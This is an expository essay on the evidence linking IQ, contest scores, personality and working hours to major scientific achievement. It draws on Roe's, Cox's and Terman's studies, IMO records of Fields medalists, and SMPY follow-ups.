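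The verbal median is almost as implausible. The United States had about 28 million men aged 30 to 59 in 1950. If 1 person in 185,000 has a verbal IQ of 166 or more, only about 150 of them did. Half of Roe's scientists, about 30 men, would have been among those 150, leaving about 120 among all other American men that age. A distribution with a fatter tail than the normal curve would produce more such men, but a score of 166 would then be more common than 1 in 185,000.

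### Hsu's comparison with scientists in general

Hsu argued the opposite in 2008, years before Hoel's criticism. He puts the average IQ of a science PhD at roughly 130. If IQ made no difference above that level, he argues, the most eminent scientists should average about the same. Roe's group scored far higher, so he concludes that IQ must still matter among scientists. He repeats the argument in *Roe's scientists* (2016) and counts her study alongside SMPY and Terman's study as evidence that ability in the far tail makes important scientific work more likely.

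Hsu is right to compare eminent scientists with PhDs, because the usual comparison with the general population shows only that scientists are clever. But both groups' scores must be on the same scale. Hsu's average of 130 for PhDs comes from other tests, and Roe's verbal figure of 166 for eminent scientists comes from her uncertain conversion. If her estimates are 15 points too high and the PhD average is right, the eminent scientists' advantage falls to 21 points on the verbal test and 9 on the mathematical one, and they score 8 points below the average PhD on the spatial test.

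The Columbia students are a better comparison because they answered the same questions. Any sensible conversion gives a scientist an IQ above the students' average only if he outscored the average student on the test. If Roe took the students' average IQ to be between 130 and 140, her median scientist clearly outscored them in verbal and mathematical reasoning and did about as well in spatial reasoning, despite being older. This holds even if the IQ scale is inaccurate at the top.

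Roe's comparison students, however, were a poor substitute for ordinary scientists because they were at a college of education. Wolfle (1952) compared the scores of American students in different subjects on an Army aptitude scale. Students in the physical sciences scored highest, while education students scored near the bottom, ahead of those in home economics and physical education. The physical sciences other than chemistry led the next field by only two points, and most neighbouring subjects were no more than one point apart, but the gap between physics and education was substantial. Roe's scientists could therefore have outscored her education students without being abler than the average physicist or chemist.

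Roe (1951), in *A Psychological Study of Eminent Biologists*, acknowledged that she had no direct comparison group. The psychologist Chambers later used a comparison group in his own study, matching each of about 370 chemists and psychologists nationally recognized for their research with a less distinguished colleague of the same age, sex, discipline, education and opportunity for research. But his questionnaires covered personality and life history and did not measure ability, so his study cannot settle the disagreement between Hsu and Hoel.

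Hsu also claims, without support from Roe's data, that a short test can identify the 95 or even 99 percent of people who are very unlikely to succeed in science. A cutoff that excludes 99 percent of people is an IQ of about 135. Roe's spatial median was 137, so nearly half of her eminent scientists would have scored below or very close to that cutoff on the spatial test, even with her generous conversion. A cutoff for people's *best* score might work better, but Hsu doesn't propose one.

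Gwern's *Anne Roe's Studies of Eminent Scientists* (2016) credits Roe with avoiding the ceilings of ordinary tests and calls her results broadly similar to SMPY's. The results are similar in direction, but SMPY's strongest finding is that higher scores within the top 1 percent are associated with more patents and papers. Roe could not look for such a pattern because everyone she tested had already succeeded.

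Roe's study is still good evidence that eminent scientists of her time were very able and that their strengths varied widely. Its exact numbers, especially those above 160, are not reliable. If the score conversion is 10 or 20 points too generous, an average in the 140s seems a fair guess for the group's best abilities. This estimate fits the middle version of the earlier model, in which laureates average 145, but it is too rough to rule out 135 or 155.

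### Absorption in work

The tests were only a small part of Roe's project. She also interviewed the scientists at length about their childhoods and careers, and gave them two personality tests, including the Rorschach inkblot test. She found many differences between fields. In interviews, for example, social scientists showed more interest in people, and physicists thought more in symbols.

Roe concluded that the only thing the whole group had in common was absorption in their work. They had worked long hours for many years, often with few holidays and little interest in anything else, because they preferred their research to other ways of spending time. In *A Psychological Study of Physical Scientists*, Roe (1951) considered this absorption necessary for success like theirs but probably not sufficient.

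This finding has the same weakness as the test scores. Roe interviewed no unsuccessful scientists, so she could not tell whether they were any less absorbed in their work. Eminent men in their late forties may also remember being more single-minded early in their careers than they were, or may work so hard because success has brought them laboratories and students. Still, after going to such trouble to measure the scientists' intelligence, Roe was most impressed by their absorption in their work. She wrote that she did not believe in "creative ability" as a single thing that some people have and others lack, and that she expected to reach the same view of intellectual ability.

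### The scores reported for individual laureates

People who argue that genius does not require a very high IQ regularly cite three Nobel laureates. All three scores come from childhood, and the name of the test is given for only one.

The physicist Richard Feynman supposedly had an IQ of 123, 124 or 125. The figure of 125 usually comes from James Gleick's biography *Genius* (1992), which attributes it to a school test. In a family story, his sister Joan, also a physicist, found their school records, which listed her score as 124 and his as 123. Hsu gives 124 and says Feynman took the test in grade school. Nobody seems to have published the record or identified the test. Feynman finished high school in 1935, so the test was older than any in current use, although Hoel calls the score a "modern IQ".

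Hsu thinks the test had a ceiling of about 135. If Feynman got the top mark in mathematics and 115 in the verbal part, his overall score would be about 125. This is plausible, since Feynman was one of the winners of the 1939 Putnam competition, the leading American mathematics contest for undergraduates. But the overall score is undocumented, and Hsu has no record of the separate marks he assumes to explain it. His claim that Feynman would have scored above 190 in mathematics on Roe's test also relies on the least trustworthy part of her scale.

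The IQ scores usually given for James Watson, who shared the 1962 Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, range from about 120 to 124. They appear to be based on his own memory of a school test, and the people who repeat them do not name the test.

Shockley's scores are the best documented. Joel Shurkin's biography *Broken Genius* (2006) reports that he scored 129 on the Stanford-Binet at about age eight and 125 a year later. Both are old-style scores, so the modern equivalents could be lower.

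The scores are weak evidence, although they seem low for three of the most famous scientists of the century. In the earlier model, laureates who average 145 as adults would have averaged only about 132 as children, and a third of them would have scored 125 or lower at school. Even if laureates average 160 as adults, about one in eight would have scored that low.

About 650 people have won a science Nobel, and those who grew up in the United States after 1920 often took a school IQ test. If 100 of them did, and the adult average is 145, the model predicts that about 33 scored 125 or below, so three stories are far fewer than expected. The stories are also a biased selection, because a laureate's score of 123 makes a better anecdote than a score of 141.

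Alvarez, who scored too low on Terman's largely verbal test to be included in his study, may still have been weak on verbal questions as an adult. Roe never published his individual result, but the lowest verbal score among her experimental physicists was 121.

The higher IQ figures in circulation are often even less reliable. Einstein's supposed IQ of 160 does not come from a test, and neither does Stephen Hawking's, who told an interviewer in 2004 that he had no idea what his IQ was. Hoel estimates Einstein's IQ at 120 to 130 from school and college marks that were good but not outstanding, but this is also a guess. Einstein took the entrance examination for the Zurich Polytechnic about a year and a half early, before he had finished studying some of the subjects, and his marks reflect his teachers and interests as much as his reasoning.

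### Other tests of working scientists

In the best-known study of ordinary working scientists, published in *Nature* in 1967, Gibson and Light gave the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard individual test, to 148 members of the University of Cambridge's staff. The scientists averaged about 126, a score that roughly 1 person in 24 reaches, and ranged from about 110 to just over 140. Mathematicians, chemists and biochemists scored somewhat higher than social scientists and agricultural scientists.

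These figures are more trustworthy as IQs than Roe's, because the test had proper norms and a trained examiner gives it to one person at a time. Although Cambridge was one of the strongest scientific universities in the world, the average scientist there scored about 40 points below Roe's verbal median and 11 below her spatial median.

Part of the difference probably comes from who was tested, since Roe took only the most eminent people in each field. Part may come from the Wechsler test, which had few questions hard enough to separate people above 140. But this ceiling cannot be the main reason, because most of the Cambridge scores were well below it. Roe's conversion most likely overstated her scientists' scores, which would explain much of the rest.

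The Cambridge scores are also a better baseline for Hsu's argument than a figure of 130 with no named source. If scientists at a leading university average about 126, a true average of 140 to 150 for Roe's group would put eminent scientists one to one and a half standard deviations above their colleagues. If the group's true average was nearer 130, the difference would almost vanish, and the surviving data cannot rule out that lower average.

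At least one scientist with a post at Cambridge had an IQ of 110, which is higher than the scores of about three-quarters of the population. The importance of that person's research is unknown. The study tested only people who were already scientists, so it doesn't show how likely someone with an IQ of 110 is to become one.

Bayer and Folger (1966) asked whether IQ predicts influence among scientists. They compared the school IQ scores of a couple of hundred American biochemists with how often other scientists cited their work, and found a correlation of about −.05, which is practically zero.

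This is the most direct evidence against Hsu's view, but it has limits. All the biochemists had doctorates, which excludes most people with ordinary scores, and a correlation shrinks when the range of scores is narrow. Their IQs came from school tests with low ceilings, taken a decade or more earlier. With 200 people, a result of −.05 is compatible with a true correlation between about −.19 and .09. This rules out a strong link between school scores and citations within this group, but not a weak one. Even a weak link could matter at the very top, because a small difference in average ability can produce a large difference in how many people pass an extreme level.

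Citation counts are also an inconsistent measure of major work, because a paper describing a useful laboratory method can receive far more citations than one reporting a discovery that changes a field.

### Cox's estimates for historical figures

Catharine Cox, a psychologist who worked with Terman at Stanford, estimated the childhood IQs of 301 famous people who lived before IQ tests existed (Cox, 1926, *Genetic studies of genius*). She reversed Terman's approach, which was to start with bright children and see how eminent they became. She took her subjects from the top of a list of eminent men that the psychologist James McKeen Cattell had compiled.

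She collected what biographies reported about each person's early years, such as letters, school marks, early writing and the age at which the child began to read. She and other raters then judged what mental age those accomplishments implied. Each person received one IQ estimate for childhood up to 17 and another for early adulthood up to 26. Like Terman's scores, these were ratio IQs.

Cox's IQ estimates averaged about 135 for childhood and 145 for early adulthood. She thought both averages were too low because raters gave lower estimates when the biographical record was sparse, putting people close to 100 if little was known about their childhood. She devised a correction that raised the averages to about 155 and 165.

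Goethe's IQ was estimated at 210 and Leibniz's at 205. Books have repeated these figures ever since, including Roe's *The Making of a Scientist*. The physicist Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son, received an estimate of about 105 for his childhood, mainly because little had been written down about it.

Faraday's rating shows that the method measures how much evidence of precocity survived. Children of educated families had tutors and relatives who kept their letters, while poor families left few papers. Biographers also look for early signs of greatness in people who are already famous, and Cox and her colleagues knew they were rating the childhoods of Newton and Goethe.

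The correction does not solve the problem, because it raises the scores of people with thin records by assuming they were brilliant, which is what the study was meant to test.

Cox found a correlation of only about .25 between her IQ estimates and her subjects' eminence, which fell to about .16 after she allowed for the quality of the records. These correlations are hard to interpret because everyone on Cattell's list was extremely eminent, his ranking depended on how much space reference books gave each person, and errors in both measures push the correlation towards zero.

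Cox also rated 67 character traits in 100 of the people with fuller records. From an early age, they stood out for persistence, confidence in their abilities and strength of character. She concluded that people with high but not the highest intelligence, combined with the greatest persistence, will achieve more than people with the highest intelligence and somewhat less persistence.

Writers on talent often quote Cox's conclusion about persistence, and it agrees with what Roe heard from her scientists. But the evidence for it has the same faults as the IQ estimates. People who give up early do not get biographies, and a biographer who knows that a subject finished a great work will naturally describe years of determined effort. Cox had no comparison group of persistent people who failed. Most of her 301 subjects were also not scientists, and persistence may matter differently for the statesmen,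 soldiers, writers and artists among them.

### Nothing newer on laureates

Since 2000, no one appears to have published intelligence test results for a group of Nobel laureates. Claims that the average laureate has an IQ of 145 or 155 are usually based on Roe's or Cox's studies, or on no test.

Nobel laureates would be hard to test. Many are past 60 when they win, and scores on fast reasoning tasks have been falling for decades by that age. Comparing them with people their own age gives only a rough idea of how they ranked at 25, when many were starting the work that won the prize. They also have little to gain from being tested, and a low score would be embarrassing and certain to appear in newspapers. The closest thing to a group result still comes from the handful of laureates in Roe's sample, but she reported their scores only as part of the totals for their fields.

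## Fields and Turing laureates: contest results and early talent

No one appears to have published IQ scores for any group of Fields medalists or Turing laureates. For mathematicians, results from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are a useful substitute. Secondary-school pupils have competed in it since 1959, and its organisers publish every contestant's score. Computing has no equally good record of early ability, so there is much less evidence on Turing laureates.

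### Fields medalists who competed at the IMO

Each country sends up to six pupils, all under 20 and not yet at university, to the International Mathematical Olympiad. They get nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. About half of the contestants win medals, with roughly two silvers and three bronzes for every gold.

Of the 68 people who had won the Fields Medal by 2026, 17 had competed at the IMO.

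| Best IMO result | Number | Fields medalists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 13 | Drinfeld, Yoccoz, Borcherds, Gowers, Perelman, Tao, Ngô, Smirnov, Avila, Mirzakhani, Scholze, Deng, Tsimerman |
| Silver | 2 | Margulis, Lafforgue |
| Bronze | 2 | Lindenstrauss, Venkatesh |

At least seven of them had a perfect score in some year. The latest is Jacob Tsimerman, who won gold in 2003 and gold with a perfect score in 2004. He and Yu Deng, who won gold in 2006, are the two former contestants among the four 2026 medalists, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026).

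The figure of 17 out of 68 understates the link, because many earlier medalists had no chance to compete. Only Eastern European countries took part at first. Britain and France joined in 1967, the United States in 1974 and China in 1985. Since 1990, 16 of 38 medalists were former contestants.

Some of the others were also outstanding at school. John Pardon, a 2026 medalist, never competed at the IMO but won three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics. But June Huh, who won in 2022, wanted to be a poet and turned to mathematics only near the end of his undergraduate degree.

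### Agarwal and Gaule's study of contestants

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 contestants whose last IMO was between 1981 and 2000, whereas the count of medalists starts from the winners. Agarwal and Gaule matched the contestants' names to databases of mathematics doctorates and papers, and to lists of Fields medalists and of speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where speaking is an honour for leading researchers.

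About 22 percent of the contestants had a doctorate in mathematics, 1 percent had spoken at the congress, and ten people had won the Fields Medal. Those ten were more than half of the 18 Fields medalists born between 1963 and 1982, the birth years that match these contests, but only 1 in 470 of the contestants.

Contestants with higher scores achieved more on every measure. Agarwal and Gaule compared people from the same country and allowed for the year of the contest. Each extra point went with:

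- a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate
- 2.6 percent more papers and 4.3 percent more citations
- a 0.1 percentage point higher chance of speaking at the congress
- a 0.03 percentage point higher chance of a Fields Medal.

Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. The Fields Medal estimate implies that 20 extra points would raise the chance of winning by 0.6 percentage points, three times the average chance of 0.2 percent. However, the estimate comes from only ten winners and assumes that every point adds the same amount, which is unlikely for such a rare outcome.

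Agarwal and Gaule then compared the contestants with other mathematicians. Gold medalists with a mathematics doctorate were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments. Seven of these 145 gold medalists won, or about 1 in 20, compared with about 1 in 1,000 of the 9,049 graduates of the top departments. The gap in papers and citations was much smaller, so a high score seems to matter more for exceptional work than for routine research.

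These results agree with SMPY's findings on patents and papers within the top 1 percent. But IMO contestants vary in ability more than it seems. A low scorer may be the sixth-best pupil in a small country, so part of the trend compares exceptional mathematicians with merely good ones. The evidence is less consistent at the top of the scale. Lyu (2025), in *Young Math Talents in the U.S*, found no significant link between rank and later career among award winners in the Putnam, the American contest for undergraduates.

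A larger study covers science as well as mathematics. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) checked which of the 2,125 people who won any of 126 scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023 had competed in any of five school olympiads. About 1 in 56 IMO gold medalists had won one of these prizes, compared with 1 in 862 graduates of Caltech, which had the highest rate among ten leading universities. Former IMO contestants won 12.6 percent of the mathematics prizes, while one former chemistry olympiad contestant won a prize and no former biology olympiad contestant did.

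That 12.6 percent is far below the IMO's share of recent Fields Medals. Many winners of other prizes are older and grew up before their countries took part. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Fields Medal's age limit may also favour people who show early promise. The IMO may therefore predict Fields Medals better than it predicts great mathematics in general.

### Equal scores, unequal careers

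Contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They also produced roughly 29 percent fewer papers and received roughly 43 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these two gaps as 34 and 56 percent, but those figures are differences in logarithms.

Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if all contestants had done as well as those from rich countries, the group would have produced 10 percent more papers and received 17 percent more citations. They could not establish why contestants from poorer countries did less well. Poorer countries have weaker universities, and a talented graduate may need a better-paid job. Some pupils may also have entered mainly to win a university place and had less interest in mathematics. Contestants who left mathematics may have done valuable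 work elsewhere, though they found no sign that medalists from low-income countries were more likely to hold academic posts in other subjects.

The study also leaves out people who never reached the IMO. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but supplied 64 percent of the gold medalists. Africa has produced three gold medalists and Romania 86, according to the IMF's *The Economics of Talent* (2025). Natural ability alone can't explain that gap, since Romania has about 20 million people and Africa well over a billion.

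### Why a contest score is not an IQ score

A contest score depends on training as well as ability. IMO problems need no university mathematics, but they come from a few areas, such as geometry and number theory, and practice with similar problems helps. Many countries run training camps. India rose to fourth in 2024 after it improved how it finds and trains talented pupils, not because its children suddenly became more intelligent. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean a teenager's ability to solve problems, whether it comes from nature, practice or both.

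Interest matters too, because few people spend years on contest problems without enjoying mathematics or competition. Women have made up less than 10 percent of IMO contestants. Of the three women who have won the Fields Medal, only Maryam Mirzakhani competed in the IMO.

These influences make the IMO a poor measure of intelligence but probably a better predictor of mathematical achievement than an IQ test, since research also requires knowledge and sustained interest. The link between IMO scores and careers probably doesn't come from the prestige of a medal, because contestants who just reached the score for a higher medal were no more likely to earn a doctorate than those who just missed it.

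### Terence Tao's childhood scores

Terence Tao, one of SMPY's participants, has the best-documented childhood record of any Fields medalist. The Australian education researcher Ken Clements tested him at age seven and published the results. Tao answered all 60 questions correctly on a mathematics test for secondary-school pupils. At eight he scored 760 on the mathematical part of the SAT, 60 points above SMPY's cutoff for 12-year-olds in its top group. His score can't be ranked exactly because there are no norms for eight-year-olds.

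Terence Tao won bronze at the IMO in 1986, silver in 1987 and gold in 1988, and is still the youngest winner of each medal, according to Cliffipedia's *List of International Mathematical Olympiad participants*. He scored 40 points when he won silver and 34 when he won gold, because the 1987 problems were easier and gold that year required a perfect score.

Websites often give Tao an IQ of about 230. That is above the top of even the extended scale of the current Stanford-Binet, so if the figure comes from a test at all, it is probably a ratio IQ.

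Tao's record shows that extreme ability can be visible at seven or eight, and that a child with such scores can go on to do major work. It can't show how often this happens, since people remember his scores partly because of what he did later. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to know what became of every child with similar results, and there have been very few.

### The thin record on Turing laureates

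About 80 people have won the Turing Award since 1966, and nobody seems to have compiled their school results or test scores. The International Olympiad in Informatics, the computing contest, began in 1989, too late for anyone who had won the award by 2024 to have competed. Agarwal and colleagues included the Turing Award in their list of prizes but gave no separate figure for it.

Biographies supply only scattered facts. Most laureates have doctorates, but Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, stopped at a master's degree, and Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, stopped at a bachelor's. Many of the early laureates studied mathematics or physics because universities did not yet teach computer science.

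Some laureates did badly at school. John Backus, who led the team that created the programming language Fortran, was a poor pupil, and the University of Virginia expelled him for skipping classes. The Army later sent him to study engineering after he did well on its aptitude test. Diffie did not learn to read until he was about ten, but his test scores later got him into MIT. In both cases the tests were a better guide than the school record, but biographers chose these two stories because they are surprising, so they don't support a claim about the other laureates.

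### Are top young performers and top adults the same people?

The best young performers and the best adult performers are mostly different people, according to *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review in *Science* by Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025). The review combined 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers in science, sport, music and chess. It also concluded that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had performed worse early on than those just below them. These findings challenge the popular idea that great scientists start as prodigies, though Tao's career fits it.

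Newspaper-friendly figures such as "nearly 90 percent different" come from athletes, chess players and students. The evidence on Nobel laureates is of another kind.

| Laureates | Comparison group | How the laureates differed |
|---|---|---|
| 330 in physics and chemistry | 1,595 nominees who never won | Lower citation rank in the early part of the 28 years before the award or nomination |
| 45 German science laureates | 307 winners of Germany's highest science award | Fewer student scholarships, later first full professorship, more work in other fields |
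| 510 science laureates | 2,900 scientists honoured by the Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences | More activities outside science |

"Early" in the first row mostly means the start of an adult research career. None of these comparisons measures childhood ability, and all are between laureates and other exceptional scientists. A laureate who started slowly compared with other future nominees may still have been far ahead of most scientists of the same age.

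The 90 percent figure is also less dramatic than it sounds. Güllich and colleagues calculate the overlap by dividing the number of people who were in both top groups by the number who were in either. Among athletes, 18 percent of international-level juniors reached that level as adults, and 28 percent of international-level adults had reached it as juniors. The overlap is therefore about 12 or 13 percent, and "nearly 90 percent" were in only one group. Yet Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that the odds of reaching the adult international level were 49 times as high for those juniors as for other athletes.

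The same calculation for the IMO shows that the percentage of "different people" is a poor measure of prediction. Of the 4,718 people who competed in 1981–2000, won a Fields Medal, or did both, only ten did both, so 99.8 percent are "different people". But about 2.4 billion people were born between 1963 and 1982, and only eight of those who never competed won the medal. A contestant was several hundred thousand times as likely to win as everyone else.

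Unequal group sizes cause a similar problem in the review's comparison of the top 1 percent of children on ability tests with the top 5 percent of adult earners. The review found that the two groups were 99 percent different people. But even if every one of those children had become a top earner, the figure would be 80 percent, because the second group is five times as large.

Critics focus mostly on the negative link between early and later performance. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) compares it to professional basketball, where short players seem to do well. A short player has to be exceptionally skilled to get into the league, so height looks less useful among professionals than it really is. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population and that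 the link reverses only among the elite alone.

A dice example shows how this could happen with Nobel nominees. Suppose each scientist rolls one die for early reputation and another for later discoveries, and neither roll affects the other. Scientists whose rolls total ten or more are nominated, and nominees who rolled a six for discoveries win the prize. The winners' reputation rolls average 5, and the other nominees' average 5.7. Early reputation didn't harm anyone's discoveries, but nominees with weaker discoveries needed a stronger reputation to be nominated.

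Güllich and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, replying that a narrow range of performance or regression to the mean could weaken the link between early and later success but not make it negative. They are right about those two effects alone, but in the dice example the link reverses because early reputation itself helps people get into the group. Nobel nominations plausibly work this way, since scientists nominate people they have heard of. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations, and data from chess and athletics, in which selection alone can weaken or reverse such links.

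The criticism is weaker for chess. Güllich and colleagues found that players who reached the world's top three had averaged 62 rating points less at 14 than players who peaked between fourth and tenth. Both groups qualified on adult rating alone, so early success did not help anyone qualify. Selecting only on adult rating should weaken a positive link between early and adult ratings, not reverse it. But the comparison has only 24 players, 15 in one group and 9 in the other, so a few unusual careers could account for the difference.

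## Interests, effort and personality among people of high ability

Most people with very high scores on an IQ test, the SAT or at the IMO never do major scientific work. Some of those who do are luckier, but those who do may also differ from the rest in non-cognitive factors such as interests, working hours and personality. Roe was struck by how absorbed her scientists were in their work, and Cox thought persistence could outweigh a somewhat higher IQ. Neither had a comparison group of equally able people who achieved little, but three American studies did.

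### Terman's most and least successful men

Lewis Terman's study was the earliest. In 1940, 730 of the men in it were 25 or older. Three judges independently read each man's record and rated how far he had used his ability, giving little weight to income. Terman and Oden then compared the 150 highest-rated men, the A group, with the 150 lowest-rated, the C group, on about 200 items of information. The judges rated careers in general, so a successful lawyer counted as much as a successful physicist.

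The A men had averaged about 155 on the childhood IQ test and the C men about 150. Their families differed much more.

| | A group | C group |
|---|---|---|
| Father graduated from college | 50% | 16% |
| Father in a profession, 1922 | 38% | 19% |
| Average number of books at home, 1922 | 427 | 290 |
| Brothers who graduated from college | 62% | 31% |
| Average childhood IQ of brothers and sisters tested | 135 | 120 |

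The last row suggests that the real gap in ability was wider than 5 points. A boy who scores 150 when his siblings average 120 has probably had more luck on the test than a boy who scores 155 when his siblings average 135. If each boy's later score was only .66 times as far from his siblings' average (.66 is the correlation that McNemar's estimate implies), the A men would have averaged about 148 as adults and the C men about 140. These figures are rough, because Terman had scores for only 39 siblings of the C men.

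The best-known result comes from 1940, when the men, their wives and their parents rated the men on a dozen traits. The widest gaps were in persistence, self-confidence, freedom from feelings of inferiority, and working towards definite goals instead of drifting. Writers have quoted this ever since as proof that character matters more than IQ once IQ is high.

Those ratings are suspect because everyone who made them knew how the men's careers had turned out. A wife could easily see persistence in a husband with a thriving law practice and drift in one who had held five jobs, even if the Depression had closed four of his employers. Success also makes people more confident, so the men's confidence may have followed their success. Terman's own staff judged 84 percent of the A men and 63 percent of the C men to be mentally well adjusted, based partly on years of letters and meetings. By then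 Terman had long been a mentor to many of his subjects, as Stanford Magazine describes, so he was hardly a neutral judge.

Ratings from 1922, when the boys were about 11, avoid most of this problem. Parents and teachers rated them on 25 traits, four of which concerned will: prudence and forethought, self-confidence, will power and perseverance, and desire to excel. The future A men averaged about 0.47 standard deviations higher on the four combined. With 200 items to compare, about ten would differ by chance alone, but a gap this large between groups of about 140 is very unlikely to be one of them. The two groups had the same ratings for cheerfulness, sense of humour and steadiness of mood. They did not differ reliably on a test of intellectual and social interests or in reports of special ability in science.

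By 1928, when the boys were about 17, the gap in perseverance and desire to excel was about 0.9 standard deviations, though fewer than half of each group had ratings. Some of the increase may be real, but parents and teachers could by then see which boys were doing well at school, and their ratings may reflect that.

Comparing the top fifth with the bottom fifth also makes any difference look large. A gap of 0.47 standard deviations between these groups corresponds to a correlation of only about .17 across all the men. Terman's group had an average IQ of 151, and about 7 percent scored 170 or more, so the standard deviation was perhaps 10 to 13 points. A 5-point gap in IQ is then 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which converts in the same way to a correlation of about .14 to .18. Among Terman's boys, therefore, childhood IQ and childhood ratings of will power predicted adult success about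 equally well, and neither predicted it strongly.

Even the 1922 ratings cannot show that perseverance caused the success. Boys with educated fathers may have learned to persevere at home, and would have had better chances of success anyway. Terman and Oden thought heredity might be involved because the C men's siblings had lower IQs, but said their data could not separate its influence from that of the home.

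### Values at 13 and eminence at 50

SMPY's researchers gave many of their participants a questionnaire about values at age 13. In *Psychological Constellations Assessed at Age 13 Predict Distinct Forms of Eminence*, Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) followed 677 of them for 35 years. All had scored in the top 1 percent in maths or verbal reasoning.

The questionnaire, the Study of Values, covers six kinds of value: theoretical (a concern with discovering truth), economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious. Everyone's six scores add up to 240, so a high score on one means lower scores on the others. The scores can therefore show what a child cares about most, but not whether one child is more driven than another.

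An earlier SMPY study found which combinations of SAT scores and values best predicted the subject of participants' college degrees at 23. Values explained 13 percent of the variation in subjects beyond what SAT scores explained. The researchers used these results to build two combined scores, one that was high for children with strong mathematical ability and theoretical values, and one that was high for children with strong verbal ability and humanistic values. Bernstein and his colleagues applied the same formulas, without adjusting them, to the participants' careers at 50, which is a much harder test than choosing a formula to fit those careers.

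Brasher's *Gifted kids turn 50* (2019), a Vanderbilt University article, reports that a little over 12 percent had become eminent by age 50. Hsu's *Annals of psychometry* rounds this to 10 percent. The two scores distinguished people eminent in science and technology from those eminent in the humanities and social sciences, and both groups from the rest. The same formulas worked for 605 science and engineering graduate students, whom SMPY had first tested at about 25.

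In Bernstein's example, a child with high maths scores, strong theoretical values and weak social and religious ones was more likely to end up running research at a leading university. A child equally good at maths but with stronger economic and social values was more likely to start something like a software company.

The study is good evidence that interests at 13 help to predict the *kind* of career in which an able person will excel, but weaker evidence about who will excel at all. About 80 of the 677 participants (12 percent) excelled, and they were spread over three broad categories. Each formula combines ability with values, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. According to Brasher's headline, the most successful "followed heart, not just head", but the researchers did not compare people who followed their interests with equally able people who ignored them.

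In their Duke study of children in the top 1 in 10,000, Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) similarly argue that interests and the pattern of abilities set a person's direction, while the level of ability, together with commitment and opportunity, determines how far the person gets. The study compared SAT scores with careers, so their claim about commitment is an interpretation.

David Lubinski says that assuming a mathematically gifted child will become a scientist is like assuming a tall child will become a basketball player. Many gifted children never want to be scientists, which must explain part of why so few of them do major scientific work, but it can't explain most of it. In the middle version of the earlier Nobel model, someone with an IQ of 145 has a 1 in 11,000 chance of winning a science prize. If only a quarter of such people went into research, the chance for those who did would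 still be about 1 in 2,750.

### Graduate students who became leaders in science

Effort is better studied among people who have already chosen science. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) did this in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, using the 714 doctoral students whom SMPY had recruited in 1992. The students, then about 25 and in their first or second year, answered long questionnaires on their interests, values, personality and use of time.

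Twenty-five years later the researchers searched public records to see who had become a leader in science or technology. They counted anyone with at least one of several accomplishments, such as tenure at a major research university, 75 publications, 20 patents or $2.75 million in federal research grants. By this standard, 97 of the 368 men and 55 of the 346 women were leaders, or 152 of the 714 overall (21 percent).

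Special classes, school honours and scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the usual American test for admission to graduate school, did not distinguish the leaders from the others. The GRE result is weak evidence about ability, because the average maths score was 742 out of 800 and about 30 percent of the men had the maximum score, among leaders and non-leaders alike.

Future leaders differed somewhat in personality from the other students. The students had picked adjectives that described them from a list of 300, and future leaders of both sexes described themselves as more dominant and self-confident. When these answers were converted to the five broad traits that most personality researchers use, future leaders were more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic. Men who became leaders also had stronger theoretical values and more interest in investigation,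 while the other men had shown more interest in leisure time, shorter hours and freedom from stress. Nearly all these differences were small or medium.

The clearest differences were in working hours. The last column gives the effect size *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Hours per week | Leaders | Others | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and study in graduate school, women | 58.4 | 51.2 | 0.42 |
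| Leisure in graduate school, men | 15.3 | 19.2 | −0.35 |
| Work in mid-thirties, men | 56.5 | 49.4 | 0.77 |
| Work in mid-thirties, women | 51.9 | 46.0 | 0.50 |
| Would work in an ideal job, men | 57.9 | 53.2 | 0.47 |
| Would work in an ideal job, women | 52.3 | 46.4 | 0.53 |

An effect size of 0.77 is large for this kind of research. If hours are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a man who worked 62 hours a week in his mid-thirties had about a 44 percent chance of being a leader by 50, compared with 14 percent for one who worked 44 hours.

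The mid-thirties figures have a weakness, because careers had already diverged by then. A scientist trying to win tenure has to work long hours, while someone who has moved to an ordinary job in industry may not, so some of the long hours were a result of being on the way to leadership. The graduate-school figures come from before careers diverged and show smaller differences. Among the men, hours of research and study did not differ reliably.

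McCabe and her colleagues also compared leaders with others on nearly 130 scales, so about six would differ by chance for each sex. They say they are looking for patterns and attach no importance to any single difference. The leaders' longer hours and greater confidence appear repeatedly and in both sexes, so these differences are probably real.

The criteria for leadership favour hard workers almost by definition, since someone who works 14 percent more hours will tend to reach 75 papers sooner. It is less clear that the extra hours make an idea that changes a field 14 percent more likely. The study shows that effort helps very able people become successful scientists, but it had too few participants to show whether effort also helps them become great scientists.

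### Personality and persistence in other research

The largest review of personality in scientists is still Feist (1998), *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity*, which combined studies comparing scientists with other people and more creative scientists with less creative ones. Feist found that creative people in both science and art tended to be more open to new experience, more self-confident, more ambitious and more dominant. McCabe's students described themselves similarly at 25. But many of the studies in the review tested established scientists, and confidence is one of the traits that success is most likely to change.

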